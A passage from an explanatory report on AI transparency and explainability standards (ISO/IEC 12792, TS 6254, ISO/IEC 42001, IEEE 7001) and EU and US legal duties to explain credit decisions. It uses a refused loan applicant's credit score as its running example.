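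The builders also had little confidence in the tools a standard might require. Of the 19 who answered a question about methods for interpreting a model's behaviour, about 63% distrusted the results outright, and the rest were sceptical or unsure. Builders reported misleading or wrong explanations, and pointed out that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. Some interviewees preferred linear models, which people with statistical training can inspect directly. If a standard required every lender to use a particular explanation tool, many of these builders would produce documents they did not believe.

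Hardly any of the builders' work reached the people affected by the systems. When respondents were asked what transparency they provided to these people, their only answer was that such a person generally cannot debug a system. None described any current way of informing regulators or watchdogs. The Finnish interviewees thought affected people were owed the most explanation, but in the Mozilla study nearly all explanation went to clients and colleagues. When Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky asked what the right way was to deliver transparency to different groups, half the participants did not answer.

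Common practice is a doubtful basis for a standard. A standard that copied what most companies do would require model cards, which are short documents describing a model. Many builders gave clients model cards but ranked them last among ways of informing clients. They ranked dashboards highly, though none of their organisations offered any.

Only 19 people completed the Mozilla survey, and Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky do not claim that it represents builders in general. They sought people with experience of AI transparency, who probably care about it more than most of their colleagues do. This makes it more striking that respondents said transparency was a low priority at their companies. Their experience also means that their distrust of the tools did not come from unfamiliarity.

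### Can standards and AI fit together?

Three of the Finnish interviewees doubted that a standard could keep up with AI. The telecommunications manager wanted AI standards but said of any standard now being prepared, "the same day it's finished, it's already old".

This objection combines two problems. First, the technology changes while a committee is still drafting. This would affect performance requirements less than design requirements that name a particular explanation method. Second, an individual system changes after someone has checked it. One builder in the Mozilla survey said that companies in fast-moving industries such as financial services may retrain their models every day or even every hour, without users knowing. If the lender's vendor retrained its credit model in June, test results from March would be weak evidence about the score of 540 that the applicant received in July.

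Three interviewees, including the telecommunications manager, proposed standardising the process instead of the product. A process standard might require the vendor to record each version of its model, repeat the tests after retraining and have a named person approve the release. These rules could remain useful even if the vendor replaced the whole model.

But a process standard cannot fully provide the proof that the same people wanted from a validator. The vendor could follow every step and still give the applicant a false reason for the refusal. The insurance director saw a similar weakness in data protection, where customers may feel safe because a company's staff have attended training, even though the company has a thousand data-protection incidents. A process standard guards against false explanations only if one of its steps is a meaningful test of the explanations.

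### What has changed since 2022

ISO/IEC 42001, a process standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how organisations manage their AI work. In a survey covered by *Responsible AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), 36% of respondents cited the standard as an influence on their responsible-AI practices, and 33% cited the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Neither document is a law, so voluntary standards may carry more weight than the Finnish interviews suggested, although the GDPR was the most cited influence, at 60%.

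Demand for outside checks also looks substantial, though much of the evidence comes from organisations that sell them. BSI, the British standards body, offers certification, and its *Trust in AI* (2025) reports a poll of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries. The poll found that 26% of their organisations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, and that 54% of the leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. A larger share (67%) would trust AI tools more if they knew more about the data the tools use. Only 28% knew what data sources their own business used to train or run its AI, although 51% were confident that their organisation could be transparent about its data and algorithms. A standard with a fixed list of disclosures might help these leaders more than a certificate.

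Companies that work more with AI tend to be more interested in standards. In the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ViewPoint Survey* by DNV, which also sells certification, 88% of companies that work in IT or develop AI for others knew of ISO/IEC 42001. Most companies with less experience of AI did not yet see a need for the kind of management the standard sets out. The vendor of the credit model is therefore more likely to know the standard than the lender that buys the model.

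The complaints have also become more specific. In 2022, the AI Act was still a proposal, and people wondered whether it would force them to act. After it became law, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European AI providers with 5 to 4,000 staff for *European AI Standards* (2025). Many did not know what evidence would show that they complied, particularly on bias and robustness. One manufacturing company could document how it had developed its system, as a process standard requires, but did not know which methods it could use to validate the system's performance.

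Most of the companies also thought they had too little time. They estimated that complying with a single standard takes 12 months, while *Making digital regulation work*, the OECD's summary of the same study, gives 6 to 12 months. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and companies could not expect to have finished standards that far in advance. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. The EU has since postponed the rules by less than that, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

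Small providers told Kilian and colleagues that they expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. Some legal-technology companies reported €200,000 to €300,000 a year. These estimates cover compliance with the AI Act as a whole, so explanations would account for only part of them. They are also partly guesses, because most of the standards were unfinished. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he has a professional interest in testing and in what regulation costs AI companies.

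Cost, difficult interpretation and legal pressure come up in both the Finnish interviews and this later study of mostly different kinds of companies across Europe. These findings are therefore less likely to be peculiar to Finland or to the 11 people Tamminen happened to interview. Neither study can be used to estimate what share of lenders would pay for a certificate, and neither covers what refused applicants expect from a standard.

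Small companies also have little influence on the standards they find expensive. Most of the small and medium-sized providers that Kilian and colleagues interviewed took part in standardisation rarely or irregularly, because they lacked the money, staff or knowledge. Several thought the process favoured large corporations. A vendor with 15 employees may therefore have to follow rules drafted largely by competitors that can more easily afford to comply. Some established healthcare and legal-technology companies, however, expected regulation to increase customers' trust in them.

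## What do the published standards ask for, and can practitioners use them?

A lender that wants to hold its vendor to a published standard can choose from four main documents. ISO/IEC 12792 lists information that people may need about an AI system, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes ways to explain what a system does. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency that an assessor can check. All four cover AI in general, so the lender and the vendor have to work out how each applies to a specific output, such as a credit score of 540.

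### A list of things to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), sorts information into four levels. The *context* level covers society and the environment, including consumers' needs and labour practices. The *system* level covers the product as a whole, including its intended purposes, limitations and test results. The *model* level covers the component that does the scoring, and the *dataset* level covers where the data came from, how it was prepared and what biases it has.

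The vendor of the credit model might fill in some of the entries as follows, with hypothetical answers under the standard's headings.

| Level | Heading | What the vendor might write | Where the vendor gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Consumer needs | Refused applicants need a way to correct wrong data | Complaints to lenders |
| System | Intended purposes | Estimating the risk that a consumer will default within 24 months | Product plans |
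| System | Precluded uses | Mortgages, business loans and hiring | Product plans |
| System | Functional limitations | Less accurate for people with under a year of credit history | Tests on different groups |
| Model | Features extracted from input data | 42 features, including the ratio of debt repayments to income | The code |
| Model | Algorithm used for processing | 1,200 decision trees, whose results the model adds together | The code |
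| Model | Functional correctness | Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, scores the defaulter lower 78% of the time | Tests on past loans |
| Dataset | Data provenance | 410,000 loans that four lenders made between 2016 and 2023 | Contracts with the lenders |
| Dataset | Data biases and limitations | No repayment records for people whom those lenders refused | Knowledge of how lending works |

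The vendor can complete all of these entries without knowing why the applicant scored 540. This is true even at the model level, which ISO/IEC describe as focusing on the system's internal functioning, because an engineer can count the trees, list the features and report every training setting by reading the code. Only the entry on limitations depends partly on understanding the model, because testers find only the weaknesses they think to look for. If the vendor doesn't know that the model penalises changes of address, it may never check how the model treats soldiers or seasonal workers.

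The entries are still useful. The last one means that the model learned only from people whom lenders had accepted, so its scores are less reliable for the kinds of people they used to refuse. A loan officer who knows this has a reason to check an unusual application more carefully.

ISO/IEC do not expect anyone to complete the whole list. They describe the entries as useful to consider in at least some cases, and they let organisations weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure. A vendor need not release proprietary source code, for example, and the maker of a new kind of system may have nothing to compare it with. These exceptions are sensible, but a vendor could also leave out its error rates for different groups and still say that it had used the taxonomy. One of the managers in Tamminen's study wanted a minimum list of facts that companies could add to, but ISO/IEC 12792 sets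 no minimum.

A lender can set its own minimum by listing the entries it requires in the contract, such as functional limitations, functional correctness and data biases. The lender should also name the recipients, because the standard's clause on the concept of transparency still uses the older wording, "made available".

The taxonomy also works for systems built from other companies' parts. If the vendor used a general-purpose language model to read bank statements, it could refer to that model's documentation and write its own entries only for the rest of the system. This saves work, but any gaps in the model's documentation would also be gaps in the vendor's.

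CEN, the European standards body, adopted ISO/IEC 12792 without changes, and its members had until May 2026 to make it a national standard. This gives European companies a common vocabulary but doesn't oblige them to use it. In *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, a post written for BSI when the standard was a draft, Serwano calls it a starting point, not a detailed analysis of AI transparency. ISO/IEC likewise intend it as a basis for standards specific to an industry, technology or region. A standard for consumer credit, for example, could make some of the optional entries mandatory.

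### A catalogue of ways to explain

TS 6254 deals with explanations themselves. After the definitions, it sets out the objectives of each type of stakeholder. In the loan case, the officer is an AI user, the vendor is both a developer and a provider, and the applicant is an AI subject. Auditors, regulators, data providers and others have their own headings. The stakeholder objectives take up about three pages and the methods about 25, so the document will be more useful to an engineer choosing a method than to a lender wondering what refused applicants need to know.

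The next part covers a system's life cycle from inception to retirement. For development, testing and deployment, it separates work on the explanations from how explanations can help with other tasks. When testing the credit model, for instance, the vendor would evaluate its explanations and also use them to look for faults in the model. The part also has headings for monitoring and re-evaluation, which matter if the vendor retrains the model.

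ISO/IEC then sort the methods into four families:

- *Empirical analysis* studies a system's behaviour through tests. The vendor could compare error rates for employed and self-employed applicants, or remove an input and see how much worse the predictions become, a technique called ablation.
- *Post hoc methods* analyse a model after training. A local method might attribute points to each of the applicant's details, and a global one might approximate the whole model with a short set of rules.
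- *Inherently interpretable components* are ones that people can read directly, such as the one-page table of points.
- *Architecture- and task-driven methods* make a system easier to follow by changing its design. One model could rate the stability of an applicant's income and another the burden of their debts, with a simple formula to combine the two ratings. The officer could see which rating had sunk the application, even if both models were opaque.

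Two methods in the last family have similar names but could give the applicant very different assurances. *Rationale-based processing* makes the reasons part of how the system reaches its decision, while *rationale generation as auxiliary output* produces them alongside the decision. Despite the name, text produced the second way may not be a rationale in ISO/IEC's sense. For example, a system could print "short credit history" next to every refusal of a young applicant without having used credit history. Post hoc methods can also give wrong reasons, for causes that vary by method.

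TS 6254 also gives buyers terms for describing the explanation they want. They can specify the audience's expertise, how complete and deep the explanation should be, and whether it should use numbers, pictures, text or examples. The lender might ask for a short text explaining a single decision to an applicant, and for numbers describing the whole model to the lender's auditor.

TS 6254 does not set a required level of explainability. Its introduction describes the listed methods as ones that stakeholders "can use" to comply with regulations. An annex discusses the extent of explainability, but it is informative, meaning that it provides background. If the vendor advertises that its explanations "follow TS 6254", the lender learns little more than that the vendor knows of the document.

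### Behavioural accuracy

The late draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines *behavioural accuracy* as the match between an explanation's predictions and the system's decisions. This definition comes closer than the draft's others to providing a test of explanations.

Suppose the vendor says its model refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40% of their income. An auditor applies this rule to 1,000 past applications and gets the same result as the model in 930 of them. But if indebted applicants also tend to move home often, a model that penalised only frequent moves could also match the rule in 930 cases.

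To find out whether debt matters, the auditor could take 100 refused applications, change only the debt repayments by halving them, and run the model again. Suppose the rule predicts that 80 of these people would now get the loan, but the model still refuses all 100. The rule then matches only 20 of the new decisions, which gives the auditor good evidence that debt was not the cause.

Both figures arguably measure behavioural accuracy, because the definition doesn't specify which applications to use. Testing an explanation on past cases shows whether it predicts decisions. Testing it on altered cases can also show whether it identifies what caused them, if the tester alters the right detail. A vendor that reports "93% behavioural accuracy" should therefore have to describe the cases it tested.

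The draft also uses the term *simulatability* for people's ability to work out the output in their heads from the information they are given. A loan officer could apply the 40% rule in seconds and would usually get the model's answer, so a false explanation can do well on this measure too.

TS 6254 accepts justifications as explanations, and the 40% rule might be an excellent justification. If the lender wants to know what affected the score, the contract should ask for a "rationale" instead of an "explanation", and should also require tests on altered applications.

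### The annex on limitations

An annex to TS 6254 covers ways explanations can mislead people. The draft has headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation, misinterpretation and a tendency to "abhor a vacuum", which presumably means inventing reasons where an explanation leaves gaps. A loan officer with doubts about an applicant may notice only the reasons that support a refusal. Another may see that a car loan lowered the applicant's score by 35 points and conclude that car loans cause people to default.

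ISO/IEC discuss excessive persuasion separately in an annex, including how its effects vary with people's expertise. They also list information overload, which appears to have been the problem in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. A vendor that reads the annex will therefore know that an explanation can be too convincing. However, the annex is informative, meaning that it sets no requirements, and none of its headings in the draft is about explanations that misstate the model's reasons.

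### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, and companies can be certified as meeting them. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), organisations must document the type of algorithm they use and how they train, evaluate and refine their models. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI auditors, also cites a part of the standard's Annex A on information for interested parties. The vendor could probably supply much of this with entries like those in the table above, without understanding how its model decides.

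A certificate is a kind of *attestation*, which ISO/IEC 12792 defines as a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. The standard adds that this assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Certificates come from a third party, whereas a company that vouches for itself makes only a declaration. Every attestation has a scope, the range of things it covers.

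An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's system for managing AI, including its policies, responsibilities and records. It means that an outside body checked how the vendor runs its AI work. It doesn't show that the assessors tested the credit model, that the model is accurate or fair, or that "three changes of address" really lowered the applicant's score. If the scope includes only the vendor's fraud-detection business, the certificate may not cover the credit model, so the lender should ask to see the scope before relying on the certificate. If the model is in scope, the vendor ought to have records of how it trained and evaluated the model, which would help an auditor who arrives months after the refusal.

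### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The drafters of IEEE 7001 tried to define testable levels of transparency, which ISO/IEC left out of TS 6254. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and the reasoning behind it. Winfield chaired the working group, so this is the drafters' own account.

They define transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. This is stricter than TS 6254's definition of an explanation, because a justification unrelated to the causes of the score would not count. Unlike ISO/IEC, they use "explainability" to mean the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.

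The scale for users runs from 0 to 5. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes the general wording of each level, which would apply to the loan roughly as follows.

| Level | What users receive | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | A letter that only announces the refusal |
| 1 | Accessible information on general principles, with scenarios | A leaflet on what raises and lowers a score, with two example applicants |
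| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulator in which people change an invented applicant's details and see the new score |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity | A "Why?" button that shows what lowered this applicant's score to 540 |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of its activity in a given situation | A "What if?" tool that shows the effect of asking for €10,000 instead of €15,000 |
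| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | An assistant that explains changes in the score over several months, in simpler words on request |

The drafters expected each level to be harder to provide than the one below. That makes sense for a care robot, which would have to predict its own behaviour to answer "What would you do if I fell down?" For a credit score, level 4 ("what if") may be easier than level 3 ("why"). The vendor can answer a "what if" question by running the model again with different inputs, however opaque the model is. The new score might not count as an explanation on its own, but it would be correct. To answer "why", the vendor has to work out which details lowered the score, and its method may be wrong.

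The user levels are also not cumulative. A company can offer level 2 instead of level 1, so a vendor that advertises level 4 may not provide a "Why?" button. The standard counts both people who use a system briefly and people who work with it every day as users. The same scale therefore covers the applicant and the loan officer, although the officer may need to judge hundreds of scores and the applicant only one.

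### Scales for everyone else

Four more scales cover the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The first level for the public requires a system to identify itself as autonomous. Certifiers receive evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system and, at higher levels, the source code and materials needed to repeat the tests. The levels for lawyers concern how the company is run, including whether it has a quality-management certificate, has assessed ethical risks and keeps audit trails.

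The investigators' scale is the most relevant to the lender's auditor. It is cumulative, and Winfield and colleagues illustrate it with robots. Level 1 requires a recording of the situation around an accident, and level 2 adds a timestamped log of inputs, commands and actions. Level 3 requires the log to follow an open or industry standard and to include high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.

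To meet the credit-model equivalent of level 2, the vendor would only have to store each application, its score and the time. Level 4 would be harder. A system that follows written rules can log the rule it applied, but an opaque model has no written reasons to log. The vendor would have to generate reasons with an explanation method, and the auditor would be reading that method's output instead of a record of what happened.

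A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so the vendor could print the leaflet and say that its model complies. Winfield and colleagues call such a bare statement misleading. They want companies to report the level for every group, with the evidence, in a System Transparency Assessment. A System Transparency Specification sets out the desired levels before anyone builds the system.

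Winfield and colleagues also give reasons for leaving levels out in their specification for an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner. The robot has only a few behaviours, which it signals with lights and sounds, so it doesn't need to answer questions. A lender buying a model could likewise require levels 1, 3 and 4 for applicants but leave out level 5, because most people apply for a loan only once every few years. They recommend basing these choices on an assessment of ethical risks.

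### Can anyone test the levels?

An assessor checks whether the feature that a level requires is demonstrably present. This is easy for a leaflet or a log. It is harder for the "Why?" button, because the definition of transparency requires honest information about causes. The assessor would have grounds to fail a button that gives false reasons, but Winfield and colleagues don't describe a way to detect them. Without one, an assessor may check only that the button works.

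The drafters acknowledged problems like this, including that deep neural networks are hard to explain and that explanations can make people overconfident. They deliberately set some levels beyond current practice, including some that depended on continuing research. They disagreed over whether a log is enough or people also need an interpretation of it, which can introduce its own errors. Even so, they argued that assessing a machine-learning system is worthwhile because it exposes gaps in the system's transparency. For example, a lender would learn something important if a vendor honestly reported level 2 for users and explained that it could not verify the reasons a level 3 feature would give.

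According to the AI Standards Hub, a British site that catalogues AI standards, the standard's general principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. Read literally, that principle would rule out opaque models, but a system can comply with the standard if it comes with a leaflet.

### What designers thought of IEEE 7001

Schor and colleagues studied how the people expected to use IEEE 7001 perceive its levels. They ran an online survey and follow-up interviews between September and December 2021, based on a late draft whose relevant parts did not differ significantly from the published standard. The standard uses "designers" to mean anyone who designs, builds, operates or buys autonomous systems. They analysed survey answers from 40 people, including developers, product managers, engineers, academics and entrepreneurs. Half worked in technology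 companies, and most were in Europe.

Of the 36 who answered the questions on transparency for users, 30 agreed that designing for it was important and 23 thought it was difficult. For the levels specifically, the main obstacles were a lack of time, mentioned by 24 of the 40, a clash with other priorities (18), and a lack of design tools and methods (13). Only seven would recommend standards to someone else trying to make a system transparent, while 14 would recommend asking a more experienced colleague.

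More respondents rated level 2 (interactive training material) difficult than level 3 or 4, although the drafters had expected difficulty to rise steadily with each level. Half rated level 2 difficult, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. Level 1 seemed easy to 17 of 32 people, and level 5 seemed difficult to 26 of 32. More people expected to provide level 4 (14 of 40) than level 2, 3 or 5 (10 of 40 each).

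Schor and colleagues then interviewed 22 of these people for 30 to 45 minutes each. They used two scenarios from the standard's appendices, one about a video website that moderates content and one very similar to the refused loan. In the loan scenario, a loans company asks the provider of its credit-scoring system to explain decisions to applicants, who deserve a chance to understand their assessment and to seek redress if it is wrong or unfair. The standard recommends levels 1, 2 and 3 for users in both scenarios. Each interviewee saw one scenario and one of those levels, and said whether the level was clear and appropriate.

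Only four of the 22 found the level appropriate without conditions. Eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. Showing the level before or after the scenario made no consistent difference. Responses were more negative for the credit scenario than for the other, and everyone who saw it thought the level was incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the situation.

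Practitioners' objections were often good. A product manager at a finance company said that applicants need to know how to improve their score, and without this, information is "just a justification from the provider". A software engineer imagined a malicious colleague who had several true reasons for a refusal and picked the most offensive one. A UX designer (someone who designs how people interact with a product) saw no point in building a simulator for applicants.

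Level 4 could address the product manager's complaint, since a "What if?" tool shows applicants which changes would help, and it may be the most useful level for a lender. But the standard does not recommend level 4 for the credit scenario, so the researchers did not show it to the interviewees.

More than half of the interviewees also thought the levels contained too little information to implement. The software engineer, asked about level 1, wanted to know who the users were, what they needed to know and whether any had disabilities. Without those details, the engineer could not say whether a system provided accessible information. Another interviewee asked how detailed a level 3 explanation should be.

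Many of the 22 practitioners were new to standards in general. Eighteen did not use any to design the parts of a system that users see, and ten did not seem to know what an official standard was or gave the GDPR as an example. Instead of standards, they used internal guidelines or well-known advice on interface design.

### How much the trial shows

Some of the criticism may result from how the researchers ran the interviews. The credit scenario calls for three levels together, but each interviewee saw only one. Someone who saw the leaflet without the "Why?" button could fairly call it incomplete, even if the full set would have satisfied them. The interviewees also saw only short extracts on slides, whereas a team adopting the standard would presumably work through all of it.

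The 22 interviewees came largely through the lead researcher's professional and online networks. Most worked in France, and only 18% were native English speakers, which may explain some of the confusion over wording. They were divided among two scenarios, three levels and two orders of presentation, so the sample is too small to show which level is best. The study measured designers' opinions, and no one built an explanation to any of the levels and tested it on applicants.

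A defender of IEEE 7001 can reply that a general standard does not have to give design instructions. Winfield and colleagues wrote it as an "umbrella" for everything from toys to medical software, and chose not to specify how to provide each kind of transparency. Schor and colleagues accept this, and say they were not assessing the standard as a whole. This is a good answer to complaints about format and layout, because a rule about fonts or videos that suited a loan applicant would be useless for a vacuum cleaner.

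It works less well for the engineer who could not tell whether a system met level 1. Winfield and colleagues wanted the definitions to be precise enough to tell whether a given measure is present. If two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same leaflet is "accessible", the level is not very testable. Several interviewees asked for examples, which would help without turning the standard into a manual. An annex could show a leaflet that passes and one that fails, with the reasons.

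### Use since publication

The drafters hoped that more specific standards would follow, with numbers such as 7001.1 and 7001.2, and said that these would be one sign of success. The IEEE published IEEE 7001 in March 2022, a little over five years after approving the project (IEEE, 2022). In December 2025 it still listed the standard as active, but the working group had no projects under way and had produced no other standards. Other groups may still write a version for consumer credit. Until then, the lender has to adapt the levels itself. It can read the standard free of charge, whereas ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the 45 pages of ISO/IEC 12792.

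Researchers and auditors still cite IEEE 7001, mostly as a general reference. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* links it to the broad category of transparency and explainability, along with IEEE 2894, a 2024 standard that sets out an architectural framework for explainable AI. The taxonomy does not match IEEE 7001's individual levels to particular risks. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, cites IEEE 7001 and the EU's AI Act as examples of the growing demand for explainability. It also reports a call for standards on how to build explainability into a system, and a proposal to define explainability more formally, which would help people identify which aspects of it they can measure.

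## What must be explained by law, and can European standards turn that into tests?

No law requires a lender to follow any of those four standards. But it has less choice about explaining its decisions, at least in the EU, where the AI Act and the GDPR both give people rights when software helps decide whether they get credit.

The AI Act classes scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Under the Act, the vendor that puts the credit model on the market is the *provider*, and the lender that uses it professionally is the *deployer*. The provider has most of the duties because it controls the design.

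### What the AI Act requires

Article 13, the main rule on transparency, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

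Articles 12, 14 and 86 also bear on the refused loan.

| Article | Who mainly benefits | What the Act requires | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Auditors, authorities, the vendor and the lender | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | A log of scores, errors and changes to the model |
| 13 | The lender | The lender can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Instructions on what a score of 540 means and when not to rely on it |
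| 14 | The loan officer | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | A way to set the score aside |
| 86 | The applicant | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision | An answer to "Why did you refuse me?" |

Article 12 leaves the provider to work out which events to log. The Act sets minimum contents only for logs from remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial law requires. Six months would often be too short for an auditor who wants to compare credit scores with defaults, because a borrower may take two years to default.

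Article 14 addresses the over-reliance that researchers have found in experiments. The loan officer must be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily. The officer must also be able to interpret the score correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or override it. The article does not name any tools or set an accuracy requirement for them.

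Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. If the lender refuses everyone who scores under 580, it can easily describe the system's role, but the main elements of the decision are harder to explain. It could say that the main element was a score of 540, which would be true but would tell the applicant almost nothing.

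### What "sufficiently" leaves open

Suppose three vendors sell models that all give the applicant a score of 540. The first vendor states in its instructions that 9% of past borrowers with similar scores defaulted. The second also lists the five details that lowered this applicant's score the most. The third provides the same list, along with test results showing how often the details in such lists really lowered the score.

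Any of these would let a loan officer interpret the score in some sense. Article 13 does not specify which of them is sufficient, or who at the lender has to be able to interpret the output. A risk analyst might find the default rate adequate, while the officer who has to answer the applicant's call would not.

Article 13 requires the type and degree of transparency that will help providers and deployers meet their duties under one particular section of the Act, such as monitoring the system and assigning competent people to oversee it. The lender's duty to give the applicant an explanation comes from Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so Article 13 does not clearly oblige the vendor to make that explanation possible. A careful lender would require this in its contract with the vendor.

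The Act lets vendors of credit-scoring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to check their reading of "sufficiently" before a model goes on sale. If a market surveillance authority later disagrees with that reading, the vendor could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Vendors therefore have good reason to want a standard that defines "sufficiently" in terms they can test.

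### What a refused customer can demand

The EU's Court of Justice has been more specific about explanations under the GDPR. On 27 February 2025 it ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had concluded from Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment that the customer could not be relied on to pay.

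The customer complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court found the company had broken the GDPR, but the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided the company had already disclosed enough. The customer appealed, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

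The ruling requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the customer's personal data to reach the result. The customer must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The company must explain the process even if it is complicated.

The court held that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough for the customer. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

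The words "actually applied" rule out a justification based on factors the system did not use, such as the applicant's debts if the credit model gave them no weight. The court's suggestion is still realistic for an opaque model, because the vendor only has to run the model again with different data.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the customer's right of access against the company's interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice held that this must be decided case by case, so a country cannot have a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

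This right to an explanation applies to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A lender that refuses everyone who scores under 580 is clearly relying heavily on the score. If the loan officer really weighed the score against other evidence, the GDPR right might not apply, but Article 86 still could, because it covers decisions people base on a system's output.

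US lenders have had a more specific duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot merely write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so an applicant could learn that "length of residence" was a principal reason without learning how many more years would have been enough.

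### How a request becomes a harmonised standard

The AI Act leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In outline, it has five steps:

1. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular articles of the Act. It first did so in May 2023, before the Act became law, and revised the request in 2025.
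2. Experts in the bodies' AI committee, JTC 21, write the drafts. Commission officials attend meetings, advise on the law and comment on the drafts, but do not write them or vote.
3. National standards bodies collect comments on each draft and vote on it. This stage is called the *enquiry*.
4. The committee revises the draft, and CEN and CENELEC publish it. A second vote normally comes first, but in October 2025 the two bodies agreed that delayed AI standards could skip it if they passed the first.
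5. The Commission assesses the published standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step has legal effect. From then on, authorities must presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, according to the European Commission's revised request. A vendor may comply another way, but it must then demonstrate compliance itself. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

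The Commission plans to assess the AI standards with a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible, so that they can show compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

Logging fits this checklist well because two assessors who check the same log should get the same result. A requirement that the score be "sufficiently transparent" would fail the checklist unless the committee specified who has to understand what, and how to test whether they do.

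Companies had hoped to reuse international standards, but the Commission has rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to cover Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers to have a quality-management system. It found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their concepts of "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a vendor no presumption of conformity.

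### What the drafts ask for

JTC 21 is addressing Articles 12, 13 and 14 in three parts of one series, prEN 18229. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Document | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft, with a German edition dated January 2027 |
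| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft, with a German edition issued on 7 August 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published in 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Supports work on 12 | Final draft in June 2026 |

The division of the series into parts has changed more than once. The plan listed by the Serbian standards institute (ISS, 2025) put logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1, and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed Part 3 as "Transparency and human oversight". By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), published by Luxembourg's government portal on quality and standards.

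**Logging.** The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. An *event* is a change in states or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. If the credit model normally receives new repayment data every night, a night without new data would count as an event. A fall in the accuracy of the model's predictions or in the quality of its data can also be an event.

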